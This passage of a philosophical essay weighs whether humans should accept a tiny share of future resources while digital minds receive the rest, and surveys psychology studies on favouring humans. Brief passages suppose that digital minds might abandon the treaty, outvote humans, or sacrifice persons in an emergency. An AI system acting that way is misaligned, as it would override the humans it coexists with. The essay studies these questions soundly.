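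If 500 is the limit, humans who accept the logarithmic model can no longer use partiality to justify refusing the split once the economy exceeds 50,000 times its present size. The limit of 500 is a judgement, and the same paper supposes that parents may count their own child's welfare hundreds or thousands of times as much as an unrelated child's. But even a limit of 5,000 would justify refusal only up to 500,000 times today's economy. Both figures are based on kinship, which Mogensen thinks is a far stronger bond than others, such as living through the same period of history. The limit for fellow humans in general should therefore be much lower. He also thinks that the favouritism people *must* show their relatives is much weaker than the favouritism they *may* show them, so anyone who claims a duty to favour humans can justify less than someone who claims only a permission.

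### Who is choosing

A private owner may keep some of her wealth or give it all away. Humans who decide together may also have reasons that none of them has alone. Mogensen imagines two mothers whose children are drowning along with a stranger. Acting together, the mothers can save exactly two of the three. Neither mother alone has reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, yet together they have most reason to save the two children. Every human is somebody's child or friend, so an assembly acting for all humans could have reason to favour them that doesn't depend on their shared species. It would have a similar reason to favour a digital companion whom one of its members loved.

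An official such as a finance minister may give her own salary to digital minds, but not the pension fund, because it belongs to other people. Something each citizen may choose to give can therefore be forbidden to her unless the citizens agree. The citizens may still be wrong to refuse. As Kagan points out, it can be wrong to force a sacrifice on someone who is morally obliged to make it.

States already put their own citizens ahead of needier foreigners, as Shulman and Bostrom point out. Most rich countries spend less on foreign aid than the 0.7 per cent of national income that the United Nations set as a target in 1970. A state that treated digital minds as states now treat foreigners would give them a tiny fraction of its wealth, and few of its voters would think they had done wrong.

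The analogy helps humans only if states are right to behave this way. Cosmopolitans, who hold that people's moral claims do not depend on their nationality, think states are wrong to do so. Peter Singer argued in a 1972 essay that a child's distance from us makes no difference to our duty to save her. On his view, the neglect of foreigners is a reason to reform aid, not a model for dealing with digital minds. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who is more moderate, thinks we have real obligations to strangers but that these do not override our concern for our families and countries. On Appiah's view, humans would owe existing digital minds something like a decent minimum and could favour their own side with the rest. Shulman and Bostrom urge caution about favouring one's own side, because people once used similar views to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals.

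Robert Goodin argued in 1988 that each state should look after its own citizens because this is an efficient way of making sure everyone has someone to look after them. On this view, refugees without a state of their own have a claim on all states. Digital minds without a government to protect them would be in the same position, and "citizens first" would be a poor reason for turning them away. If they became citizens, putting citizens first would favour them. Shulman and Bostrom point out that democratic principles would then give a digital majority control over welfare payments and the system of property.

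Somebody who designs rules for both groups cannot favour either. Thomas Nagel, in *Equality and Partiality* (1991), looked for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, an idea he took from T. M. Scanlon. He thought that people see the world both from their own position and impartially, and that both views affect what they can reasonably reject. Humans could reject option B, under which they would die. Existing digital minds could reject a rule that let their owners delete them to save a trivial sum. The test is much less decisive in other cases. Nobody can reject a rule just by adding up many small complaints. A human with 1,000 times today's income has only a weak complaint about losing half of it, and a mind that does not exist has no complaint. A designer might find that the split and several larger human shares all pass the test.

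Nagel feared that if rich and poor were too far apart, no principle would be acceptable to both, because the poor could reasonably reject slow change and the rich could reasonably reject drastic change. A very rich economy might avoid this deadlock, since humans might have to give up little to meet the needs of existing digital minds. The deadlock would return if developers kept creating minds with needs of their own. Nagel also wanted institutions to take on much of the responsibility for impartiality, so that individuals could live their own lives. Humans would then have to be impartial when writing the rules, but could favour their own side when spending what those rules left them.

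One person's permission to refuse the split does not make it wrong for other humans to accept it. If the woman with the AI shares keeps her ten units of income and her neighbour gives away everything beyond his basic needs, both act permissibly, and she has no ground for stopping him. A treaty that binds all humans is a harder case, because one person's refusal could block what others want to give. She may vote against it, but to show that it would wrong her, she must appeal to something other than the prerogative, such as a property right, a promise, or the associative duty that humans may owe one another.

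Digital minds could claim the prerogative too, as they could other forms of partiality. On the logarithmic curve, a human who lives on a hundredth of today's average income gains about as much from a little extra money as a digital mind loses by giving it up, so even a very small prerogative would let digital minds refuse to help.

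## What might people want for humanity that a tiny share cannot buy?

How strongly a person favours humans makes little difference if a tiny share can buy what she wants for them. The earlier calculations assumed that humans' interest in the split was in consumption, but people may also want humanity to survive, to grow, to govern itself or to have no rivals. Money helps a great deal with some of these aims and hardly at all with others.

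### Keeping what exists

In the posthumous essay *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the left-wing political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a kind of conservatism, a bias towards keeping valuable things that exist even when something more valuable could replace them. One of his examples is a college that teaches only undergraduates. New professors want to admit doctoral students because this would improve the undergraduate teaching. An older professor may object that teaching only undergraduates is part of what the college is, and that the college is valuable as it stands.

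*Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* explains that the professor's two objections correspond to two ways of valuing something. In particular valuing, people value a thing for being the particular thing it is. They might refuse to alter St Paul's Cathedral even to make it more beautiful. In personal valuing, they value a thing because of its relation to them. A musician may keep the battered instrument she learned to play on, for example.

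Cohen applied both to human beings. Even if genetic manipulation could remove bad features such as envy, he would not want it to remove them all, partly because they help make humans the particular creatures we cherish. He thought anyone has a reason to preserve humans, because they are valuable, and that we have an additional reason because "they are us".

Pugh and colleagues note that Cohen conceded that a large enough gain in value can outweigh the conservative bias, though he thought it fitting to mourn what was lost. They also raise the objection that his conservatism may just be status quo bias, the common tendency to prefer what one already has.

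Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three explanations of the conservative intuition. Roughly, the reason to keep a valuable thing might come from its existence, from the attitude that valuing it involves, or from what destruction would do to the thing itself. Nebel favours the last. If he is right, we seem to have reason to preserve every valuable thing that exists, which would include digital minds once they exist.

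Under option C, new minds appear beside humanity, and nothing that people already value, such as a cathedral, is destroyed. As long as the economy is rich enough for the human share to sustain every human, a conservative has no reason to demand more. Great wealth could worry her, since people with 1,000 times today's income could afford to redesign their children.

She may also care which resources humans receive. By mass, a ten-thousandth of the solar system is about 33 Earths. That is enough to leave the Earth, the Moon, Venus and Mars as they are, but not Saturn, which weighs as much as 95 Earths. Someone who wanted to keep Saturn's rings would need a treaty that protected them, whoever owned the planet.

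### The dispute over successors

Some people think humanity should be willing to give way to a successor. According to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a 2026 Vox article by Sigal Samuel, Daniel Faggella told a symposium in New York that trying to preserve the species as it is would be silly. Faggella, who promotes the idea of a worthy successor to humanity, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it now, and asked whether humans were the best carrier.

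A more careful case starts from impartiality. If AI systems will have interests that count as much as ours, their civilisation could contain as much good as a human one, and anyone who puts humans first needs a better reason than that we are human. Human extinction would still be terrible, because eight billion people would die, but it would not end everything of value. Humans might also use the future badly, by taking factory farming to other planets or creating digital minds that suffer.

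In her post *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. She opposes replacing humanity because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She would not kill or sterilise her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. The philosopher Robert Adams suggested in 1979 that people may legitimately prefer humanity's continuation to its replacement by a more excellent species.

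Panickssery says that biology has hardwired this preference in her, but that is a weak defence. One commenter reported an equally hardwired urge to hurt opponents, and worked hard to suppress it. Comparing the preference to love of family is a stronger defence, since most people still endorse loving their relatives on reflection. The comparison is imperfect, though, because she knows her relatives but hardly any other humans.

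In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit (2025) asks why the idea of succession might spread and sets aside whether it is true. This kind of explanation cannot settle the dispute, because a successionist could explain loyalty to the species in the same way. Groups whose members feel such loyalty tend to last.

The dispute is mostly about option B. Under C, a successionist who wants as much digital flourishing as possible loses one part in ten thousand, and Panickssery's family is safe. A commenter on her post proposed a similar compromise between "Mundane Mandy", who wants her friends and family to flourish in their biological bodies, and "Galaxy-brain Gavin", who is impartial and does not care what minds are made of. Mandy would get everything within a billion light years, and Gavin would get the rest. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, Mandy's share depends heavily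 on how far Gavin's region extends. If it extends to 45 billion light years, as the commenter supposed, she gets about 0.001 per cent of the total, a tenth of the human share under C. If it extends to 10 billion, which the commenter later accepted might be closer, she gets 0.1 per cent, ten times the share under C.

Someone else replied that Mandy does not want to risk everything she cares about now for a small chance of Gavin's utopia. This seems the better objection. A person who wants humanity to survive has little reason to object to C as a final division, but she may object to building super-beneficiaries if that carries a serious risk of ending in B.

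People may also care about what happens in the remaining 99.99 per cent. Another commenter imagined Bob, who would not accept the destruction of Earth's ecosystems for any amount of gold, and Bill, who would not accept endless animal suffering in those ecosystems in return for gold. A person who thinks it sacrilege to make artificial minds gets nothing she wants from C, and she would be no happier if humans had 99 per cent and digital minds had 1 per cent.

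Someone who dreads digital suffering is easier to satisfy, because measures to prevent it would matter more to them than the size of the human share. Shulman and Bostrom want any consensus policy to include measures against the mass production of misery, even if those measures leave humans somewhat worse off.

### Many more humans

Panickssery would like our actual descendants to spread over the planets, even if this were slower and produced less total welfare. This aim is harder to reconcile with the split. In the earlier calculation for a growing population, people who gave human welfare enough extra weight wanted all resources to go to humans. Whether they should want that depends on whether it is worth increasing the human population without limit.

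One argument for wanting a vast human population is that a happy life is good, and the trillionth happy life is as good as the first. But this is just as true of happy digital lives, which would probably take far fewer resources to support. To use the argument against giving humans a tiny share, one has to add that a human life is worth many digital lives, and the objection then rests entirely on that extra weight.

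Partiality does little to justify that weight, because nobody has a relationship with people who do not exist. A father's love for his two daughters gives him no reason to have eight more. Someone may well want her family line to continue, and would feel a loss if it ended, but a family can last forever without growing. Panickssery says she values her children regardless of whether they can have children of their own.

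People might instead value a large population for what it makes possible. A humanity that lived on many planets would be harder to wipe out and could keep more languages, arts and ways of life going. Each extra person adds less to these benefits as the population grows. A trillion people at today's average standard of living would use 125 times what the world produces now, which fits within a 0.01 per cent share once the economy is 1.25 million times its present size. It is hard to think of a language or an art that needs more than a trillion people.

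People who want growth for its own sake will be disappointed under any division. Suppose humans had 0.01 per cent of the Sun's output, each person used as much energy as today's average, and the population doubled every 30 years. The share would support about 2 billion times as many people as are alive now, and the population would reach that size in about 930 years. Having the Sun's whole output would allow only another 400 years of growth. Space travel would not solve the problem, because nothing travels faster than light. The territory within reach therefore grows at most with the cube of time, and a population that keeps doubling eventually outgrows it.

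Most people do not seem to want endless population growth. In nearly every rich country, women now have fewer than two children on average. But today's preferences may not last, because groups that want large families will make up a growing share of the population.

### Running our own affairs

People might want humans to govern themselves, which a comfortable life doesn't guarantee. Shulman and Bostrom compare humans in a digital world to other costly minorities, including white rhinos and the British Royal Family. Both are provided for, but keepers decide where rhinos in a reserve live, and Parliament can change the terms on which the Royal Family lives in its palaces.

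Digital minds would also have to keep to the compromise, and Shulman and Bostrom worry more about this than about reaching it. Digital minds would outnumber humans and think faster. To a mind that ran 1,000 times as fast as a human brain, a century-old treaty would seem 100,000 years old. The first digital minds would therefore have to support the treaty and also design successors who supported it.

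Votes would not protect humans either. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would have to change so that nobody could win an election by making copies. For example, a person might have to share her one vote with all her duplicates. This rule would stop digital minds from gaining votes by copying themselves, but it would not help humans if digital minds were already the majority when it took effect.

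Even a much larger share might not give humans control. When a people relies on its own strength, its safety depends on how much it has compared with everyone else, so the enormous absolute wealth that makes the split attractive is of little use. With 0.01 per cent of resources, humans could hold off all the digital minds together only if a unit of resources did about 10,000 times as much in defence as in attack. With 10 per cent, it would have to do nine times as much. Someone who trusts only strength should reject the split, but she should be nearly as worried about a 10 per cent share, which is a thousand times as large.

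Small peoples usually keep their independence by other means. Liechtenstein has about 40,000 inhabitants, roughly one for every 11,000 people in the European Union. It abolished its army in 1868. It is rich and governs itself, though in return for access to the EU's market it adopts many EU rules that it has no vote on. The Åland Islands, a Swedish-speaking part of Finland, have about 30,000 people. The Finnish parliament cannot change the law on their self-government unless the islands' own parliament agrees.

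Other small peoples have fared much worse. In an 1868 treaty the United States set aside the Black Hills for the Sioux, and in 1877, after prospectors found gold there, it took the land back. The Supreme Court upheld an award of compensation in 1980. The Sioux have refused the money, which has since grown to more than a billion dollars, because they want the land. Liechtenstein's neighbours have little to gain by taking it over. Humans under C would be more like the Sioux, since they would hold resources that could support a great many digital lives.

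A territory of their own and a veto over changes to the treaty could do more for humans than a 1 per cent share without either. One commenter on Panickssery's post suggested that most people might one day regard having an unenhanced child as child abuse, because the child would be more likely to suffer. Parents who disagreed would need a law that left the choice to them, rather than more money, and under C a digital majority might write the law.

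Giving humans everything would not guarantee self-rule either. If a few owners of AI companies held most of the wealth, ordinary people might have no more control over their lives than they would under a digital majority.

A more ambitious aim is for humans to steer civilisation as a whole. This is possible under C only if digital minds accept human direction while owning nearly everything. A head of state can have authority without great wealth, but only as long as the wealthy and powerful accept it.

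### No rivals with stronger claims

Nicholas Agar would prefer that humanity's rivals never existed. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argued that what is valuable for one species may have no value for another, so humans can have good reason to reject a future that would be excellent for posthumans. Shulman and Bostrom cite the book for the argument that super-beneficiaries, once they existed, would have the strongest claim to scarce resources. On this argument, humans might then have a duty to hand over everything, which they can avoid by not creating super-beneficiaries.

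People avoid obligations in this way all the time, though it may sound like a trick. For example, a couple may decide not to have children so that they can travel. They avoid a large obligation, and hardly anyone thinks they wrong the children they never have.

Agar was concerned about more than wealth. In a 2013 essay he argued that beings with higher moral status than persons are possible, and that creating them would be wrong because it would put ordinary persons at risk of serious harm. In an emergency, for example, such beings might be justified in sacrificing persons to save themselves. A larger human share would not remove this risk. The American philosopher Allen Buchanan had argued that nothing can have higher moral status than a person. If he is right, this risk disappears, but super-beneficiaries could still have stronger claims to resources.

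Another reply to Agar is that refusing to create super-beneficiaries could waste an enormous amount of good. Shulman and Bostrom consider people who are unsure whether creating happy beings matters. On some methods of deciding under moral uncertainty, these people should spend everything on super-beneficiaries, even if they think this is unlikely to be best. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible that they should reserve at least some resources for existing humans, even if they think spending everything on super-beneficiaries is likely to be better. Neither result supports creating no super-beneficiaries.

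The appeal to harm also covers fewer people than it seems to. A decision as large as whether to create digital minds would affect who meets whom, and so which children are born. Most humans alive a few centuries later would not have existed had we decided differently. A person-affecting view covers people who are alive now, but, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, it would presumably give us no duty to avoid creating super-beneficiaries for the sake of those later humans.

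Refusing to create digital minds could also mean giving up much of the future's wealth, though nobody knows how much useful work requires a mind with interests. And because digital minds are easy to copy, one country that ignored a ban could create billions of them.

If digital minds kept to C, humans would never lose more to their strong claims than they had agreed to give up, which answers much of Agar's worry about resources. But Shulman and Bostrom also ask whether an arrangement that looks fair in advance would still be permissible once digital minds existed. If it would not, humans under C would be living on wealth that they ought to give away. Someone who minds being in the wrong as well as being poor therefore has a reason to prefer a world without digital minds that have such claims, and changing the human share would not satisfy her.

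### Who counts as humanity

People who want something for humanity need some idea of who belongs to it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli observes that writers who worry about human extinction seldom explain who they mean by "us". He approaches the question through theories of what each of us is. Animalists think we are human organisms, while others think we are minds, which persist through such things as memory, character and plans.

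Suppose the environment deteriorated so badly that people could survive only by gradually replacing everything except their brains with artificial parts. Animalists would have to call this extinction, even if everybody survived the process with their memories intact. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about extinction would disagree, and thinks they should therefore prefer the view that we are minds. On that view, uploaded humans can also be some of us, if a computer can support the right kind of mental life.

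A similar question is which of our descendants count as part of humanity. Toby Ord, who wrote a well-known book on threats to humanity's future, wants "humanity" to include any new moral agents we give rise to. Sauchelli considers a narrower definition that covers *Homo sapiens* and any other organisms with the right connection to us, such as a later species that could understand and develop our culture. This includes our evolved descendants and excludes dangerous AI systems, but it also excludes uploaded minds, so people who hope to live on in a computer cannot accept it.

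If we are minds and a computer can support everything that matters in a mind, then some AI systems might be part of humanity. Sauchelli imagines them as exceptionally gifted relatives. On this view, if an engineered pandemic killed every *Homo sapiens* but these systems survived, humanity would not be extinct. This reasoning seems to skip a step. Memory and character explain how a particular person persists, but a newly built AI does not continue anyone's life. It would be a new arrival, like a baby, and would need some other connection to the group it joined.

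Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a philosopher who writes on extinction, thinks that human bodies are part of what we value about humanity, because it may matter to us that beings with such bodies go on achieving things. Sauchelli replies that she needs to explain why this bodily kinship should matter, which Williams refused to do. Sauchelli doubts that AI systems, at least of the current kind, can be some of us, because he is not convinced that the right kind of consciousness can exist in digital form. He adds that they might deserve moral consideration anyway.

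Panickssery might accept uploading herself and her family and simulating their evolution at great speed, if the copies were faithful and every generation in between really lived, because she values each person in the chain.

How the split would work depends on whether uploaded humans count as human. If they do, they draw on the human 0.01 per cent. If one upload and all her copies each made a new copy every day, they would outnumber today's population in 33 days, so the treaty would need a rule about copies. If uploads count as digital minds, they can draw on the other 99.99 per cent, and anyone who found the human share too small could upload to gain access to the larger one. People who think that we are minds could then regard much of the digital wealth as humanity's own. Animalists, who think that we are organisms, would say that humanity was dying out and leaving its share unspent.

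## How strongly do people in fact favour humans?

On the earlier figures, someone who rejects the split in a very rich economy because she favours humans has to give human welfare about 100,000 times as much weight as digital welfare. Psychologists have studied how people choose between humans and other beings, mostly animals, and a few of their results are precise enough to compare with that number.

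### When the other mind is equal

People might save a human before a chimpanzee because of species, or because they think the human has the richer mind. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022), in *Humans first*, tried to separate these reasons in six online studies of 2,217 Americans. In one study, 250 people imagined a mentally impaired human and a chimpanzee with the same fatal disease and only enough medicine for one. The researchers told them that both had the same mental capacities and could suffer equally. Of the participants, 77 per cent said one should save the human, 20 per cent said either choice was equally right, and 2 per cent chose the chimpanzee. Even when the chimpanzee had the higher capacities, 66 per cent chose the human.

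In another study, 253 people considered a scenario in which technology had given some chimpanzees minds at or above the normal human level. When the two minds were equal, 70 per cent chose the human and 27 per cent thought either choice equally right. When the chimpanzee had the better mind, 53 per cent still chose the human and 29 per cent chose the chimpanzee. Kagan thinks most people who rank humans above animals are personists. But a strict personist would be indifferent between a human and a chimpanzee with an equal mind, and only about a quarter of these participants were.

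People favoured humans less strongly over aliens than over chimpanzees. Caviola and colleagues asked 214 people about the Atlans, an invented species with minds as advanced as ours. Of those who considered a human rescuer, 56 per cent said she should save the human and 43 per cent said she should toss a coin. In a study of 559 people, the average participant was indifferent between an Atlan with an advanced mind and a human with a basic one. Whether Atlans were typically clever or typically simple made no significant difference, which suggests that Cohen's appeal to the standing of one's kind does not describe how most people think.

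The other half of the 214 considered an Atlan rescuer instead. Forty per cent said the Atlan should save its fellow Atlan, 46 per cent said it should toss a coin, and only 14 per cent said it should save the human. The 14 per cent most clearly believe that humans have a higher standing, because someone who only favoured her own kind would not expect an alien to put humans first. Many of the others seem to accept something like Nozick's principle, which would also let digital minds favour their own kind.

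Caviola and colleagues also compared helping with harming in a study of 249 people. They found that 63 per cent would help a human instead of an Atlan, but only 35 per cent would harm an Atlan to help a human. For a monkey with the same capacities, the figures were 82 and 57 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because the harming question offered a choice between acting and doing nothing, while the helping question offered a choice between two actions. Still, it suggests that people would more readily let humans keep unclaimed wealth than let them delete digital minds to get it.

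### One human or a hundred dogs

Measuring how strongly people favour humans requires varying the numbers on each side, not just offering a choice between one human and one alien. Wilks et al. (2021) did this with humans and animals in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*. They asked 222 American adults and 207 children aged five to nine to imagine two sinking boats, only one of which they could save. In some choices, one boat held one person and the other held 1, 2, 10 or 100 dogs or pigs.

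Among the adults, 85 per cent saved one human over one dog, and 61 per cent saved one human over 100 dogs. The abstract's claim that "almost all adults" did the latter overstates the figure for dogs. Among the children, 71 per cent saved 100 dogs over one human. When the choice was between one human and one dog, 35 per cent of the children chose the human, 28 per cent chose the dog and the rest could not decide. The children valued pigs less than dogs, but most still saved ten pigs over one human.

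In a second experiment, 61 children and 64 adults said what a man who always does the right thing would do, and the results were similar. The participants therefore seem to have been reporting moral views, not just tastes.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), by far the largest study, used a website about driverless cars to collect nearly 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw a car with failed brakes and chose whom it should hit. The scenarios varied nine features, including the number of victims, their age, and whether they were humans or pets. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, sparing more lives and sparing the young.

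Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about themselves. No group, whether by age, sex, income, education, politics or religion, preferred on average to spare the pets. Visitors who were more religious favoured humans somewhat more. Caviola and colleagues had expected religious people to be more likely to think that humans outrank aliens, but found no such link. Perhaps most believers don't think the doctrines that put humans above animals apply to other intelligent beings, but the sample of 214 was also small.

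### Choices about machines

These experiments concern animals and imaginary aliens, and people may think differently about computers. In a 2019 study, Sari Nijssen, Markus Paulus and colleagues asked participants whether they would sacrifice a human, a human-like robot or an obviously mechanical robot to save a group of injured people. The more human a robot seemed, and especially the more feelings people attributed to it, the less willing they were to sacrifice it. This is some evidence that believing a machine has feelings affects moral choices, but it does not show how people would choose between a single human and a machine they were sure could feel.

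The Sentience Institute, a research group, surveyed US adults about AI in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69 per cent supported banning sentient AI. Some people must have supported both, which is consistent if, like Agar, they would rather not create beings with strong claims on us. Attitudes may have shifted since 2023 as AI systems have become more capable and familiar.

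None of these studies had people divide wealth between humans and digital minds. The rescue choices are the nearest substitute, so any estimate of how much extra weight people give humans has to come from them.

### The implied weights

An adult who saves one human over 100 dogs treats a human life as worth more than 100 dog lives. But if an average person has about 40 years left and an average dog about six, the dogs together lose 600 years of life and the human loses 40. Assuming that a year is equally good for both, the choice then implies giving a year of human life more than 15 times as much weight as a year of dog life. The table converts each weight into the size of economy at which the person would find 0.01 per cent of everything enough for humans, using the logarithmic model with a fixed human population.

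| Answer | Share of adults | Implied weight on humans | Economy at which 0.01% is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin between a human and an equally gifted alien | 43% | 1 | 100 times today's |
| Save the human instead of that alien | 56% | above 1 | above 100 times |
| Save one human over 100 dogs, counting years | 61% | above 15 | above 1,500 times |
| Save one human over 100 dogs, counting lives | 61% | above 100 | above 10,000 times |

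Most of these weights are lower limits. A person who saves the human instead of the alien might count humans a million times as much, or might use species only to break ties, as Pugh and colleagues suggest. Wilks et al. asked about no more than 100 dogs, so we cannot tell from their results how many adults would save one human over 100,000 others. Rejecting the split in the largest economy considered earlier takes roughly that much partiality. Many adults might show it if the others were dogs, but this seems much less likely for the 43 per cent who would toss a coin between a human and one alien.

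### Why the conversion is rough

The human in the sinking boat stands to lose everything, but under the split in a very rich economy she loses only the benefit of a larger fortune. Someone who would save her rather than 100 dogs may see no reason to keep buying her second homes at the expense of others. A question closer to the split would be whether a very rich person should keep half her income or spend it on digital lives.

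Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019), in *The moral standing of animals*, found that people's scores on a speciesism questionnaire help predict their charitable donations and the time they give to animals. According to a post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre, people with higher scores were also more willing to spend time helping homeless people than helping to establish basic rights for chimpanzees. These results rank people by how speciesist they are, but don't measure how much more they value a human than another being.

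Respondents may also doubt that the other being has the mind the researcher describes. Caviola and colleagues excluded 41 people from their first study for rating the chimpanzees' mental capacities lower than the humans' after reading that they were equal. Including these people did not change the pattern of results. People would probably have much more doubt about a digital mind, since they know that chimpanzees are alive and feel pain. As in the earlier model, such doubt could be mistaken for a preference for humans.

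Many people may have no exchange rate to measure. Someone who saves one human over 100 dogs might save that human over any number of dogs, which would be absolute priority rather than a large *w*. The experiment by Wilks et al. cannot distinguish the two. Adults averaged 9.9 when the animals were dogs and 12.3 when they were pigs, on a scale where always choosing humans scored about 15.

But people who give humans absolute priority in a rescue will not necessarily do the same when dividing wealth. The psychologist Philip Tetlock distinguishes tragic trade-offs, between two things that people hold sacred, from taboo trade-offs, between something sacred and something ordinary, such as money. Wilks et al. call their dilemmas tragic. If people came to regard digital lives as sacred too, sacrificing them to make rich humans richer would be a taboo trade-off, and the people who refuse to put a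 price on human life might be the most outraged by it.

A middle answer is also hard to interpret. In the first chimpanzee study, participants could say that it was equally right to save either individual. People who give both the same weight would naturally choose this answer, but so would people who think rescuers are permitted but not required to favour humans. The implied weight of 1 therefore probably misdescribes some people who believe in such a prerogative.

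### What people would accept, and whether they are right

Awad and colleagues argue that any rules ethicists agreed on for driverless cars would be useless if the public rejected them and refused to use the cars. An agreement on the split would similarly need humans' support for as long as they could block it. The rescue studies suggest that a policy of treating digital persons exactly like humans would meet resistance, though perhaps not from everyone. They provide much less evidence about reactions to a policy that left every human very rich. Most participants were Americans recruited online or people who chose to visit a website about car crashes, and researchers cannot yet survey the digital minds who would have to keep the agreement.

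Public opinion does not settle what the rules should be either. Awad and colleagues compare their results with the guidelines that a German ethics commission wrote for automated driving in 2017. The commission agreed with the public that human life comes before animal life. Sparing the young is also one of the strongest preferences in the data, but the commission prohibited distinctions by age, and it may have been right to.

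Caviola and colleagues go further and treat some of their findings as evidence against the preference for humans. They allow that mental capacity and group loyalty can arguably justify putting humans first in some cases. But they say that valuing humans more from everybody's point of view, merely because they are human, "clearly seems like a bias", and they conclude that prejudice is part of why people put humans first. Caviola, Everett and Faber had earlier suggested that similar mechanisms might underlie speciesism and other forms of prejudice.

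The experiments do not support that conclusion by themselves. They show that species affects people's choices even when mental capacity is equal. Calling the remaining preference a bias assumes that species does not matter morally, which defenders of speciesism deny. Williams could even have welcomed the results, since many participants apparently treat being human as a reason in itself. The findings are a problem for people who defend human priority by appealing to mental capacities and also claim to explain what ordinary people think.

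Caviola and colleagues speculate that the preference for humans grew out of our tendency to favour our own group, and that people also want to look fair to others who might cooperate with them. *Becoming speciesist* (Caviola et al., 2025) describes species and mental capacity as cues that people probably use to recognise socially relevant beings. If that is right, the feeling that humans come first may reflect whom our ancestors could cooperate with and be no evidence of who matters. But the same explanation applies to the feeling that intelligence matters, so a personist who uses it against speciesism weakens her own view too. The wish to look fair might also explain why so many people tossed a coin between the human and the alien.

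Wilks et al. think that adults' strong preference for humans is at least partly an ideology that people learn as they grow up. The children and adults in their study had similar beliefs about how intelligent and sentient dogs and pigs are, yet made very different choices. That is good evidence that something other than beliefs about minds affected their choices. But learning a view from others does not make it false, since people also learn in childhood that slavery is wrong. The children may also have had a bias of their own, as those who regularly spent time with dogs were less inclined to put humans first, perhaps because they liked dogs.

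The preference for humans may also come partly from deliberation. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, proposed that people respond emotionally to animals according to how likeable they are, but give humans a higher moral status when they deliberate. More reflection might therefore strengthen the preference in some people.

The philosopher Travis Timmerman thinks that reflection would remove the preference for humans. He imagines Anomaly, a baby born to human parents, who has mutated genes that make her unable to reproduce with humans, so that on a genetic definition she belongs to another species. She looks human but will have the mind of a dog. Few people would say that she matters less than a human child with the same abilities, and Timmerman infers that self-described speciesists do not really believe in speciesism. Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World,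 Really*, replies that most of them would insist that Anomaly is human, even if geneticists disagreed. He adds that a person can be racist without having thought about moral status, so speciesism need not be a belief that people would state or defend. If most people rely on an everyday idea of what is human, as Grau holds, they may extend their preference to some emulations.

Whether the preference is justified may depend more directly on facts about the other beings than on facts about the people who hold it. Hopster (2022) points out in *Science and Speciesism* that even those who want to give equal interests equal weight have to find out whose interests are alike. Jeremy Bentham, whom animal campaigners often quote for asking whether animals can suffer, accepted killing them for human benefit, partly because he assumed that they had no fear of death. Later research on animal minds has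 made such assumptions harder to defend. If researchers learned that a digital mind dreaded deletion, people who had ranked it below a human because they assumed otherwise would have to reconsider.
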